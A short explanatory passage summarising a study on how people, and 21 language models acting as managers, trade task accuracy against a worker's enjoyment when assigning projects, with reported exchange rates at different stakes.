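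Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (November 2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, measured how large people think that margin should be. They asked 800 people on Prolific to play a manager who assigns projects to an AI or a human worker. Participants saw how accurate each was likely to be, and how much the worker would enjoy the project compared with the task the worker would otherwise do.

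The first 200 participants treated one percentage point of accuracy as worth about 3.5 enjoyment points. They gave enjoyment more weight when the worker would dislike the project (3.0 points) than when the worker would like it (4.1). The other 600 participants also learned how much was at stake. Their rate was 3.0 at low stakes and 6.1 at high stakes, so 30 enjoyment points offset about 10 and 5 percentage points of accuracy, respectively.

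A manager who makes this trade knowingly has not misjudged anyone's competence, so counting only right answers would wrongly treat the choice as an error. The participants were not real managers, though, and nobody was harmed by the loss of accuracy. They also knew exactly how much the worker would enjoy each project, which a real manager would have to find out.

Firms that ask a language model to assign work may get a different balance between accuracy and enjoyment than people would choose. Collins and colleagues gave the same choices to 21 models, and most also gave some weight to enjoyment. But for 20 of the 21, priorities changed more with the stakes than people's did. At high stakes, the fitted choices of 11 models always favoured the more accurate worker, however much the human worker would have enjoyed or disliked the project.
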